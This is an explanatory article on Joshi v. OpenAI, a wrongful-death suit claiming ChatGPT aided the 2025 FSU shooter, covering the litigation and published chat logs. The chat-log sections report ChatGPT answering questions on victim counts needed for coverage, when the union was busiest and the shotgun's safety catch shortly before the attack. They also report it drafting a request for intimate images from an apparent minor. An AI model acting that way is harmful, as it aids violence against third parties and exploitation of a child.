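# Joshi v. OpenAI, the wrongful-death lawsuit over ChatGPT and the 2025 Florida State University shooting

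## What happened at Florida State University, and who is suing whom for what?

*Joshi v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in the federal court in Tallahassee, Florida. Vandana Joshi filed it on 10 May 2026, a little over a year after her husband, Tiru Chabba, died in a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU). She is suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Phoenix Ikner, the student whom prosecutors accuse of the shooting. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack and encouraged him to carry it out. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT gave factual answers with information widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Associated Press).

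Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and no court has found any of Joshi's allegations true. At this stage, the parties are mostly arguing about whether Florida law would make a chatbot's maker pay for a killing by one of its users if everything Joshi alleges were true.

### The shooting

The attack took place on Thursday 17 April 2025 in and around FSU's student union. Joshi's lawyers describe it in the *Complaint* (2026), the document that opened the suit. In their account, Ikner drove into a campus parking garage at about 11:00 and spent most of the next hour in or near his car. At about 11:57 he drove to a service road beside the union and parked. He had two guns from his stepmother, a Remington 12-gauge shotgun and a Glock handgun. The shotgun did not fire, so he went back to the car for the handgun. He wounded two students on the lawn, went into the building, and shot and killed Chabba. He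 then went into the bookstore, kept firing, and killed Robert Morales. He came out at about noon and refused to obey police orders, and officers shot, wounded and detained him. If those times are right, the shooting lasted only a few minutes.

Ikner's stepmother is a deputy in the local sheriff's office, and investigators believe he fired a gun that she had once carried on duty (Payne, *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*).

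Neither of the two people killed was a student. Chabba, 45, lived in Greenville, South Carolina, and was on campus for work as a regional vice president of Aramark Collegiate Hospitality, a food-service company whose customers included FSU. Morales, 57, was a campus dining coordinator at the university.

Accounts differ on how many people survived with injuries. Joshi's lawyers count five "seriously" injured, most press reports (including Martin's and Payne's) give six wounded, and prosecutors have charged seven counts of attempted murder. One report, WFLA News' *FSU Shooting Suspect Phoenix Ikner Trial Rescheduled For Spring 2026* (2025), gives five injured and seven attempted-murder counts in consecutive sentences. The press reports don't explain the differences, but judging from the definitions, the figures probably measure different things. A count of serious injuries leaves out lighter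 ones, and a count of people hit by bullets would leave out anyone hurt while running away. Attempted murder requires no injury, since a prosecutor can bring the charge over a shot that missed, so seven charges are compatible with six wounded.

### The criminal case against Ikner

The State of Florida is prosecuting Ikner in Leon County. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. He has pleaded not guilty to all nine, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

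The trial of Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, has been postponed three times. In July 2025 Judge Lance Neff scheduled jury selection for 3 November of that year, according to WFSU's *A trial date is set for accused FSU gunman Phoenix Ikner* (2025). In September Ikner's public defender reported a conflict of interest, and Neff postponed the trial to 30 March 2026 (WUSF, 2025). He told the lawyers to be ready by then, adding "That's plenty of time", according to WFLA News. Three weeks later he granted Ikner's new defence team, which had cited its case load, a delay to 19 October 2026, according to WTXL's *Judge grants motion to delay trial of suspected FSU shooter* (2025). Ikner first appeared before the judge in person on 26 May 2026. He did not speak, and his lawyer, Blake Johnson, asked for more time again, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time*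 (2026). The trial is now scheduled for June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

A verdict in that trial would not decide Joshi's suit. OpenAI is not a party to the prosecution, and the state must prove Ikner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while Joshi has to show only that her version is more likely than not. The delay could still affect her case, because part of her claim against OpenAI is about how ChatGPT's answers affected Ikner's thinking, and he is the person best placed to describe that. He has strong reason to stay silent while he awaits a capital trial, and the Constitution's protection against self-incrimination lets him do so in a civil suit as well. His account may therefore not be available until the criminal case is over, if ever.

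The shooting has also led to a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general and to lawsuits by survivors. Cross (2026) covered Reese Gourley's suit in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, and Madison Askins filed her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in the same federal court.

### Who is suing, and whom

Joshi is suing as the personal representative of her husband's estate. Under Florida law, only the personal representative can sue over a death, and does so on behalf of both the estate and the close relatives. The relatives here are Joshi, who had been married to Chabba for eighteen years, and their son and daughter, who were ten and four when he died.

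Joshi seeks compensation for the loss of her husband's support, companionship and protection, and for her own mental pain. The children seek compensation for the loss of their father's support, guidance and instruction, and for their mental pain. The estate claims Chabba's lost earnings, his medical and funeral expenses, and his "net accumulations", meaning roughly what he would have saved from his income and left behind had he lived. The complaint gives no total and does not ask the court to order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, although Joshi said publicly, in remarks that Martin quoted, that OpenAI "need to be responsible before another family has to go through this".

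Joshi's best-known lawyer is Bakari Sellers of the Strom Law Firm in Columbia, South Carolina. When the lawyers announced the suit, Sellers said they would not allow "the American public to have clinical trials run on them" by OpenAI, according to News From The States. The team also includes James Bannister, a lawyer in Greenville, and Sellers's colleague Amy Willbanks. Its Florida members are J. Robert Bell III, who signed the complaint, and Gregorio Francis, both of Osborne, Francis & Pettis.

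The defendants are Ikner and eleven OpenAI companies. Two of the companies matter most for following the case. OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent, which Joshi holds responsible for the group's safety mission. OpenAI Group PBC is the for-profit company that, she alleges, built ChatGPT and put it on the market. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.) The rest are management, holding and operating companies, some of them little more than legal shells. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not a defendant, though Askins does sue him personally. Microsoft is not a defendant either, although Joshi's lawyers allege at some length that it pressed OpenAI to release products faster.

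Joshi mostly treats the eleven companies as one, "the OpenAI Defendants". This is understandable, since Joshi has not yet seen the group's internal records and cannot know which company did what. But it carries some risk, because the federal appeals court that covers Florida is strict about complaints that lump defendants together, and a trial judge can order a plaintiff to rewrite such a complaint.

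### The eight counts

The complaint has eight counts, each a separate legal ground for holding a defendant liable. The first six are against the OpenAI companies only.

1. **Negligence.** OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing and distributing ChatGPT.
2. **Gross negligence.** OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead in conscious disregard of people's lives.
3. **Defective design.** ChatGPT's design made it unreasonably dangerous, however careful its makers were.
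4. **Negligent design.** The designers left out safeguards that reasonable care required.
5. **Failure to warn.** OpenAI knew of risks that ordinary people could not see, and did not tell the public.
6. **Negligent entrustment.** OpenAI went on supplying ChatGPT to Ikner when it knew, or should have known, that he was likely to use it dangerously.
7. **Battery (Ikner only).** Ikner intentionally shot Chabba.
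8. **Wrongful death (all defendants).** The wrongs in the other seven counts caused Chabba's death.

The counts overlap a good deal. Counts one, two, four and six are all versions of negligence, which requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose others to harm), broke that duty, and by breaking it caused a loss that the law will compensate. Count two repeats most of count one nearly word for word and adds the allegation that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns before release. The addition could be worth a lot of money because count two is the only one under which Joshi asks for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

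Count three, by contrast, alleges strict products liability, which makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. Joshi would have to show that ChatGPT is a "product" in the legal sense, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the death. Her lawyers also file counts four and five under strict liability, but count four is really a negligence claim because it depends on whether OpenAI used reasonable care. If the judge ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, count three would fail, but Joshi could argue that the substance of count four belongs under ordinary negligence.

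Count eight, for wrongful death, adds no new accusation. Traditionally, a person's claim for an injury ended when the person died, and relatives had no claim of their own. Florida's Wrongful Death Act changed that by letting the victim's personal representative sue where the victim could have sued if he had lived. Count eight therefore fails against OpenAI if counts one to six all fail, which would leave only a claim against Ikner.

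### Why a federal court is applying Florida law

All eight counts arise under state law. The case is in federal court under diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear state-law claims when the plaintiff and the defendants are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The rule originally served to protect outsiders from possible bias in local courts. As the estate's representative, Joshi counts as a citizen of the dead person's state, South Carolina. Ikner is a citizen of Florida, and Joshi describes the OpenAI companies as mainly Delaware entities with headquarters in San Francisco.

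Seven of the eleven OpenAI defendants are limited liability companies by name, and Joshi's lawyers do not identify their owners, which could keep the case out of federal court. A corporation is a citizen of the states where it was formed and where it has its main office, but a limited liability company is a citizen of every state to which any of its owners belongs. A single owner from South Carolina would put citizens of that state on both sides of the case, and Joshi would then have to drop that company or sue in a state court. Federal judges must check this even when neither side raises it.

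Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court hearing a diversity case follows its own procedure but applies state law to the substance. The shooting happened in Florida, and Joshi brings her claims under Florida law. The judge must therefore follow the Florida Supreme Court's rulings, and predict how that court would rule on questions it hasn't decided, rather than invent a rule for chatbots. Florida's courts have rarely had to decide whether a chatbot is a product or what its maker owes to strangers, so the judge will have to predict the answers to much of this case. If the case reaches the federal appeals court, the judges there can also ask the Florida Supreme Court to answer a question of Florida law.

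### What a judge may consider at this stage

OpenAI has filed a motion to dismiss, a request to end the suit early on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, give Joshi no legal claim. The judge must take the facts in the complaint as true, draw reasonable inferences in Joshi's favour, and decide whether they support a plausible claim. The judge does not hear witnesses or decide whose account is right at this stage.

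For now, the judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, such as that Ikner asked ChatGPT a particular question on a particular day, but is free to reject its legal conclusions, such as that OpenAI "had a duty" to Chabba. Some of the most important sentences in the complaint fall between the two. Joshi's lawyers write that Ikner's conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning imminent harm. A judge could treat this as an argument rather than a fact, and decide whether it is a reasonable inference from the conversations the lawyers describe.

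The judge may also look at documents outside the complaint if they are central to the claims and nobody disputes that they are genuine. Ikner's chat logs, which Florida investigators obtained, are an obvious candidate. Joshi's lawyers quote some passages and summarise others, and OpenAI could ask the judge to read those passages in full. The judge generally can't consider expert testimony or internal company records until later in the case.

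These rules limit how OpenAI can use its public defence. Pusateri's statement that ChatGPT did not encourage harmful activity contradicts Joshi's allegations, and a jury, which Joshi has requested, would normally resolve that kind of dispute. To win now, the company needs arguments that would succeed even on her version of events. If the judge accepts them, he or she can dismiss some or all of the claims against OpenAI and can allow Joshi to file an amended complaint. If the motion fails, the case moves on to discovery without any finding that OpenAI is liable. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This would help Joshi considerably, because she does not have OpenAI's information about what its systems registered on Ikner's account.

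### The case so far

Joshi's lawyers filed the complaint on a Sunday and announced it the next day. The case number, 4:26-cv-00222-MW-MJF, ends in the initials of the judges in charge. The complaint doesn't name them, but the initials match Mark Walker, a district judge in Tallahassee, and Michael J. Frank, a magistrate judge of the same court.

By 28 September 2026, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and that it had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about duty can succeed at this stage because in Florida the judge decides whether a duty exists. The argument about knowledge involves both fact and law, since it depends partly on what Ikner typed and partly on what the law expects a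 company to notice.

By 15 October Joshi had responded to the motion, telling the court that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument suggests that the company's motion also includes a free-speech defence. As of 6 December 2026 there was no public report of an amended complaint, a reply from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling.

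## What did Ikner and ChatGPT say to each other?

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what Phoenix Ikner was planning depends on what he typed to ChatGPT. Florida investigators have the chat logs, and reporters and lawyers have published extracts. In those extracts, Ikner never says that he is going to shoot anyone, and ChatGPT never urges him to. But on the morning of the attack, ChatGPT answered his questions about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how many victims it takes to get on the news, how his guns worked and when the student union was busiest.

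Joshi's lawyers describe the conversations in much stronger terms. Their *Complaint* quotes and summarizes the logs and also draws conclusions, such as that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged Ikner's delusions". The summaries may well be accurate, but readers cannot check most of them against published messages, and the conclusions go further than any message published so far.

### How the logs became public

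OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was Ikner's, and gave the information to police. On 31 July 2025, prosecutors listed more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations among their exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* (2026). In Florida, evidence that prosecutors give the defence generally becomes a public record, so reporters could ask for the logs long before any trial.

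The Tallahassee television station WCTV first reported on the messages in early April 2026, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). Other newsrooms then got the files from the State Attorney's Office. State Attorney Jack Campbell would not discuss the messages. He compared searching someone's AI conversations to reading their diary, and said that investigators use warrants and subpoenas to do it, according to WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*.

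The logs contain more than 13,000 messages dating back to March 2024, according to a Florida Phoenix report carried by Orlando Weekly. News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026) gives the same total. If that total includes both Ikner's questions and ChatGPT's replies, the two exchanged more than thirty messages a day on average.

Prosecutors have put only a small part of this into the criminal case. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports more than 200 messages in evidence, roughly 2 per cent of the total. The figure of 270 exhibits is probably a different count, since it includes images and one conversation can contain many messages.

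Several newsrooms have the chat files, but the main press reports and the lawsuits quote a few dozen messages at most. Reporters and lawyers had good reason to choose the most alarming ones, so the extracts are a poor guide to a typical day's conversation.

### Homework, haircuts and loneliness

Much of what Ikner asked about was ordinary. Almost every day he asked for help with things like homework, relationships, clothes, haircuts or losing weight, according to Orlando Weekly. Several times a month he uploaded pictures of himself or his clothes and asked whether he looked "fat" or "ugly". ChatGPT also drafted messages for him to send to young women he liked. He talked about video games too, and once asked ChatGPT to compare him with the hero of *Dead Space*, according to News 6's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

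He was also lonely. He told ChatGPT that women "hated" him because he was ugly, and called himself an "incel", short for "involuntarily celibate", a label used by some men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner. He showed little hostility towards women, though, and complained more about men, whom he found boring. For about a year he kept bringing up a student he had gone on a date with in March 2024. She had blocked him on social media, and he sometimes worried that he might be stalking her by accident.

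Joshi's lawyers summarise this part of the logs similarly, and add that Ikner said he had experienced bullying and that ChatGPT helped him decide to go to FSU. They also allege that ChatGPT flattered him, "bonded" with him over shooting games and gained his trust. These claims are harder to assess because the complaint does not quote any of the flattery. ChatGPT may well have been warm towards him, but that could mean anything from ordinary politeness to flattery that would distort someone's judgement.

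The lawyers also write as if ChatGPT had built up a single picture of Ikner over the year. They say that by the last day it "had gathered information" that he was an FSU student who had been bullied and was interested in extremism and school shootings. This has some support. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024 that can carry details from one conversation into another, and the lawyers say it once recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian.

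But it also seems to have lost track of important facts. In September 2024 Ikner told ChatGPT that he was talking online to a fifteen-year-old girl in Italy and asked whether this was legal. ChatGPT said it was not. Six months later he asked how to get intimate pictures from a long-distance girlfriend, apparently the same girl, and ChatGPT drafted a polite request. The Florida Phoenix suggested that ChatGPT had either forgotten her age or taken her for someone else. This was a serious failure in itself, and it shows that what Ikner had told ChatGPT once did not necessarily affect its later answers.

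### Depression and suicide

Orlando Weekly reported that Ikner had made suicidal remarks to ChatGPT since late March 2024. He also asked about suicide in general terms, including how FSU deals with it and how people in Tallahassee hear about it. Joshi's lawyers say he also asked whether a suicide would make the local news, and then what would happen if the person were an FSU student.

ChatGPT sometimes pointed Ikner towards help. When he described symptoms of depression, it said it could not diagnose him, explained the symptoms and suggested that he see a counsellor, according to News 6. Joshi's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT advised him to find a therapist. On other occasions it replied with statistics or general information. News 6 described the replies as switching between concern for Ikner and clinical answers that a web search might produce.

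Accounts differ slightly on how often ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline. Joshi's lawyers say it gave the standard hotline message "only twice" in response to numerous questions. WBBJ found at least one mention of 988, the national hotline, while News 6 described a suggestion to call a crisis line that didn't include a number. All three could be right if one of the two messages gave the number and the other did not. Two such messages are few for a user who brought up suicide repeatedly over a year.

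All this advice was about the danger to Ikner himself. A counsellor might have helped him and so protected other people too, but in the published messages ChatGPT never raised the possibility of him hurting someone else. WBBJ, which drew on WCTV's review of the logs, also reported no sign that ChatGPT had confronted him over his questions about the campus and guns.

### Extremist politics and past shootings

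Ikner often discussed politics with ChatGPT. He called himself a Baptist who hated Israel, and he identified with fascists. He repeatedly wondered what would have happened if the Confederacy had won the American Civil War or Germany had won the Second World War. Joshi's lawyers say he discussed Hitler, Nazism, Christian nationalism and the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, and asked what would have happened immediately if Trump had died.

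Ikner also repeatedly brought up Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nearly a year before the shooting, Ikner asked, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" A couple of months later he asked how the American Revolution differed from modern terrorism, and he brought up McVeigh again in August and October 2024, according to News 6.

In March 2025, Ikner's questions moved from terrorism to mass shootings. He asked about the massacres at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007, and whether the killers counted as terrorists. Joshi's lawyers say that month's conversations also covered a shooting at FSU in 2014 and another at a Christian school in Nashville.

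Joshi's lawyers allege that ChatGPT "helped convince" Ikner "that violent acts can be required to bring about change", but the only answer they describe in this part of the complaint is that the Columbine killers were not terrorists "per se". That is a fairly conventional view, since most definitions of terrorism require a political aim, and it is not an endorsement of the killings. The press reports do not quote ChatGPT's answers about McVeigh either. ChatGPT may have said something worse, but the published evidence for this allegation is almost entirely Ikner's questions.

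### Guns

According to the complaint, Ikner uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns and ammunition at different times, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. The lawyers also summarise conversations about silencers, the damage that different ammunition does to the body, and which gunshot wounds are most likely to kill. If these summaries are accurate, the conversations are among the most troubling in the logs. The lawyers quote only a few words from ChatGPT's answers, so it is hard to tell how specific the answers were or how Ikner phrased his questions.

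Orlando Weekly reports that in one exchange on the day of the shooting, ChatGPT warned Ikner that the handgun's cartridges would be dangerous in a shotgun. It then asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition.

The complaint also covers this subject. The lawyers say that ChatGPT gave the warning, then mentioned a product that might get round the problem, and made "no mention of what purpose such a configuration would serve". If both accounts describe the same conversation, the lawyers left out that ChatGPT had asked about Ikner's purpose, although it asked in order to recommend something. The published extracts do not include any reply from Ikner.

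Michigan Public reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said Ikner asked ChatGPT for advice on choosing a gun and ammunition, and on when the most people would be on campus. In the published messages, Ikner asks how particular guns work rather than which one to choose. He does ask when the student union is busy, but he does not say why.

### The morning of 17 April

The previous night, Ikner had told ChatGPT that God had abandoned him, Orlando Weekly reported. He made more suicidal remarks in the morning, according to WBBJ. News 6 quotes him asking, "What's the point in this life when everybody sees you as a bug?" ChatGPT tried to console him. He next asked, according to News 6, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?"

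ChatGPT began to answer about two seconds later. Its answer appears in two lawsuits, in different words. Joshi's complaint gives a short list of media coverage, political responses and vigils. The *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* filed by Madison Askins, the survivor who is also suing, gives a longer version in which television networks interrupt their programmes, FSU goes into lockdown and the president offers condolences. Askins's version is probably closer to the original, because the Florida Phoenix, which had the logs, also mentioned the lockdown and the condolences. Joshi's lawyers seem to have condensed the answer while presenting it as a quotation.

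The shortened version does not help Joshi, because it leaves out the end, where ChatGPT asks whether Ikner would like "a breakdown of how it would play out specifically in Florida". Joshi's lawyers argue elsewhere that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking, and this question would have been a good example. The difference between the two versions also gives OpenAI a reason to show the judge the original messages.

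Ikner then asked when the last school shooting had been. ChatGPT told him it was two days earlier, and suggested that it had received little coverage because nobody had died. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. ChatGPT replied there was "no official threshold", but that three or more deaths was "often the unofficial bar" for national coverage. It listed other things that attract attention, including the type of school and the total number of victims, and said that "if children are involved, even 2–3 victims can draw more attention".

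The remark about children, which has drawn particular notice, was part of ChatGPT's explanation of how news organisations behave. Ikner had not asked about children, and ChatGPT did not suggest that anyone should attack them. But he had just asked about a shooting at his own university, and about a minute later he returned to the subject, asking "what about 3 plus at fsu". ChatGPT told him that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". According to Askins's lawyers, it cited the 2014 shooting at FSU, in which a gunman shot three people in the library.

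Later descriptions have made the question about victims sound more explicit than it was. Joshi's lawyers describe a conversation about how many "fatalities" a school shooting would need "to get the most attention". Florida's civil *Complaint* against OpenAI, from June 2026, says Ikner asked "how many people he'd need to kill to become notorious". The state's account of the chats relies heavily on Joshi's complaint, so it is weak independent evidence. In the question that reporters quote, Ikner did not mention killing or fame, or say that he would be the shooter. A reader could reasonably suspect all of this from his earlier question about FSU, but only by inference.

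Over the next two hours or so, Ikner asked about shotguns and Glock handguns, what happens to school shooters, and the student union. News 6 (2026) separately reported that ChatGPT told him people convicted of school shootings in Florida would go to a maximum-security prison. When he asked what time the union was busiest, ChatGPT said it was typically between 11:30 and 1:30 on weekdays, and also mentioned Friday evenings, when the union holds events. The shooting began just before noon on a Thursday.

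At 11:54, about three minutes before the shooting, Ikner asked his last question, which was about the shotgun's safety catch. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model. News 6 and WTXL put the question about the union last instead, perhaps because it ended a separate conversation, but neither gives a time for it. Joshi's lawyers say he asked about the shotgun after parking beside the union, but by their own approximate timetable he was still in the parking garage at 11:54.

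Joshi's lawyers also give the questions in a different order from the press accounts. They place the question about a shooting at FSU after the ones about victims and the union, as though it were the final warning that ChatGPT missed. News 6 puts it first. The News 6 order is arguably better for Joshi, because ChatGPT would then have answered the questions about victims, guns and crowds after Ikner had raised the idea of a shooting on his campus.

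### Did Ikner state a plan, or ChatGPT urge violence?

No published message does either. The closest Ikner came to stating a plan was "3 plus at fsu", which gives a number and a place but not when it would happen or who would do it. Together, the morning's questions look very much like preparation, although this is easier to see now that we know what happened next.

ChatGPT's answers do not recommend or praise violence. OpenAI's description of them as factual information fits the answers about prisons and the union reasonably well, but it fits the follow-up offers less well. Ikner could have learned from a web search when the union was busy, but ChatGPT also asked what he was planning and offered to help him choose a gun.

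Nobody has published anything more explicit, which is fairly significant. Several newsrooms and the prosecutors have the logs, and Joshi's lawyers had every reason to quote a confession from Ikner or an incitement from ChatGPT if they had found one. Instead they argue that the conversations "cumulatively" revealed his intentions, and repeatedly accuse ChatGPT of failing to "connect the dots". That would be an odd way to describe a user who had announced what he was going to do. Still, a reporter or lawyer could have missed something in the 13,000 messages.

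The published messages offer little support for the complaint's strongest conclusions. The complaint describes Ikner in the chats as a lonely, depressed young man with extremist interests, but the only delusion it identifies is his belief that he should carry out a massacre, and it does not quote him saying so. It also claims ChatGPT agreed that he was "a sane and rational individual", but does not quote that agreement. Joshi does not have to prove these things yet, and the full logs may contain better evidence. For now, her case is much stronger on ChatGPT's failure to stop answering Ikner or to question him seriously.

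Even the full logs could not establish how ChatGPT's answers affected Ikner or when he decided to attack. News4JAX reported in April 2026 that the authorities were still examining whether he had planned the shooting in advance. If he decided only on the morning of the shooting, the earlier conversations could show that he was troubled and interested in violence, but not that he had a plan.

Joshi's lawyers also say ChatGPT did not "flag or escalate" the final conversations, meaning it did not pass them to a human reviewer. They may be right, but a transcript would not normally show whether a conversation was flagged, because a company can flag one without telling the user. When the Florida Phoenix asked OpenAI how its reporting system worked and when it had contacted the police about Ikner, the company did not answer.

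## Is ChatGPT a product, and was its design defective?

Joshi's strict-liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product, because strict liability does not cover services or ideas. If ChatGPT isn't a product, she has to rely on negligence and persuade the court that OpenAI owed a legal duty to a man it had never dealt with.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a product could also affect how much OpenAI has to pay. The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that US courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases where the maker knew of a danger and gave no warning, or knew of an increased risk and didn't study it properly. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT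 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. This argument also applies to Joshi's claims.

### The arguments about the label

The Florida Supreme Court adopted strict liability in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), following section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars. Section 402A gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. In new kinds of cases, the court has looked at the purpose of strict liability and at what other states have done.

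In the *Complaint*, Joshi's lawyers point out that OpenAI's own website calls ChatGPT a "product", that millions of people use the same software, and that it has an on-screen icon people operate by swiping. They add that downloadable software is a "good" under the Uniform Commercial Code, the rules most states use for sales.

Some of these arguments don't help Joshi much. Banks call mortgages products, and the Commercial Code is mainly about contracts between buyers and sellers, not injuries to strangers. The point about scale is stronger, since strict liability developed around mass-produced goods that buyers cannot inspect. But only the app on a user's phone is really the same for everyone. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, and its answers depend on what each user has typed. Joshi's lawyers rely on this when they say that ChatGPT should have connected what Ikner had told it over the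 previous year.

They also say that OpenAI "retains control" of ChatGPT while people use it, which makes it sound like a service. Joshi can reasonably reply that the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease out goods in 1994, so a company can be strictly liable for something it never sold.

OpenAI's better argument is that if ChatGPT played any part in Chabba's death, it did so by providing information, which the company's spokesman has said was publicly available. American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls shot dead by a schoolmate in Kentucky sued the companies behind the video games, film and websites they blamed for influencing him. A federal appeals court accepted that a cassette might be a product, but held that the ideas on it were not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's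 Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and another appeals court held that the factual information in the book was not a product either.

Unlike a mushroom guide, which contains the same words for every reader, ChatGPT writes each answer for one person and can take account of what that person has just asked. Courts have also treated some information as a product, most notably navigation charts for pilots, because pilots use a chart much as they use an instrument. Joshi can argue that Ikner used ChatGPT as a tool for planning, and OpenAI can reply that people also use libraries for planning.

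### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The closest precedent is a ruling by Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. The facts below are Garcia's allegations, as set out in the court's *Order* (2025). Conway had to accept them as true at that stage of the case.

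Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen what it would say if he could come home "right now". It replied, "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

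Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, but Conway ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The design defects Garcia alleged included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and chatbots that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

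Conway had fairly little authority for this distinction. One of her main sources was a 2022 Florida trial court decision in a case where a Lyft driver had hit someone, and the victim blamed the app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed. Conway also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties had ended that case before a district judge adopted it. Courts elsewhere had split over whether social media platforms were products. In 2023, a California state judge had found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state had allowed product claims against several platforms over particular features.

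Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman. So no appeals court reviewed her ruling. The judge in Tallahassee sits in a different federal district and is free to disagree with it.

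The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than Conway did, since she excluded ideas and expressions. The law professor Goldman was more doubtful in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope", although he also raised the possibility that a flood of such suits could wipe out the AI industry.

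Other courts may soon have to decide the same question. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in California state courts in 2025 blame OpenAI for users' suicides. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes strict-liability counts for defective design and failure to warn. In September a federal judge sent that suit back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The return to state court could matter for Joshi, because a federal court applying Florida law would normally give a decision by a Florida appeals court much more weight than Conway's ruling.

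Congress could also settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product-liability law to AI systems nationwide. OpenAI could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if AI systems were already products. Joshi could answer that the bill's opening findings describe AI systems as products.

### Is Joshi complaining about design or about information?

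If the judge follows Conway, the outcome will depend on which of Joshi's allegations the judge treats as being about information and which as being about design. The claim that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busy is about information. The claims that OpenAI built ChatGPT without a reliable way of passing dangerous conversations to a human, and that it designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, are about design. The follow-up questions in the chat logs give some support to the last claim.

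Almost any complaint about information can be reworded as a complaint about design. Someone who objects to an answer can say that the system lacked a filter to block it. If that were enough, the rule that ideas are not products would mean very little, as OpenAI will presumably argue. Garcia had an easier task on this point because age checks have nothing to do with the content of any particular message.

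Joshi's allegation about human review is probably her strongest. It does not require ChatGPT to have said anything wrong, since the system could have given the same answers and still alerted someone. But it makes her claim look less like one about a defective product and closer to ordinary negligence, because it faults OpenAI for not monitoring its customers.

### Florida's two tests for a defective design

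Even if ChatGPT is a product, Joshi must show that its design was defective. Her lawyers rely on two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court endorsed the consumer-expectations test and refused to make plaintiffs prove that there was a reasonable alternative design. Joshi could therefore win without proving that a safer ChatGPT was possible, although that proof would help her.

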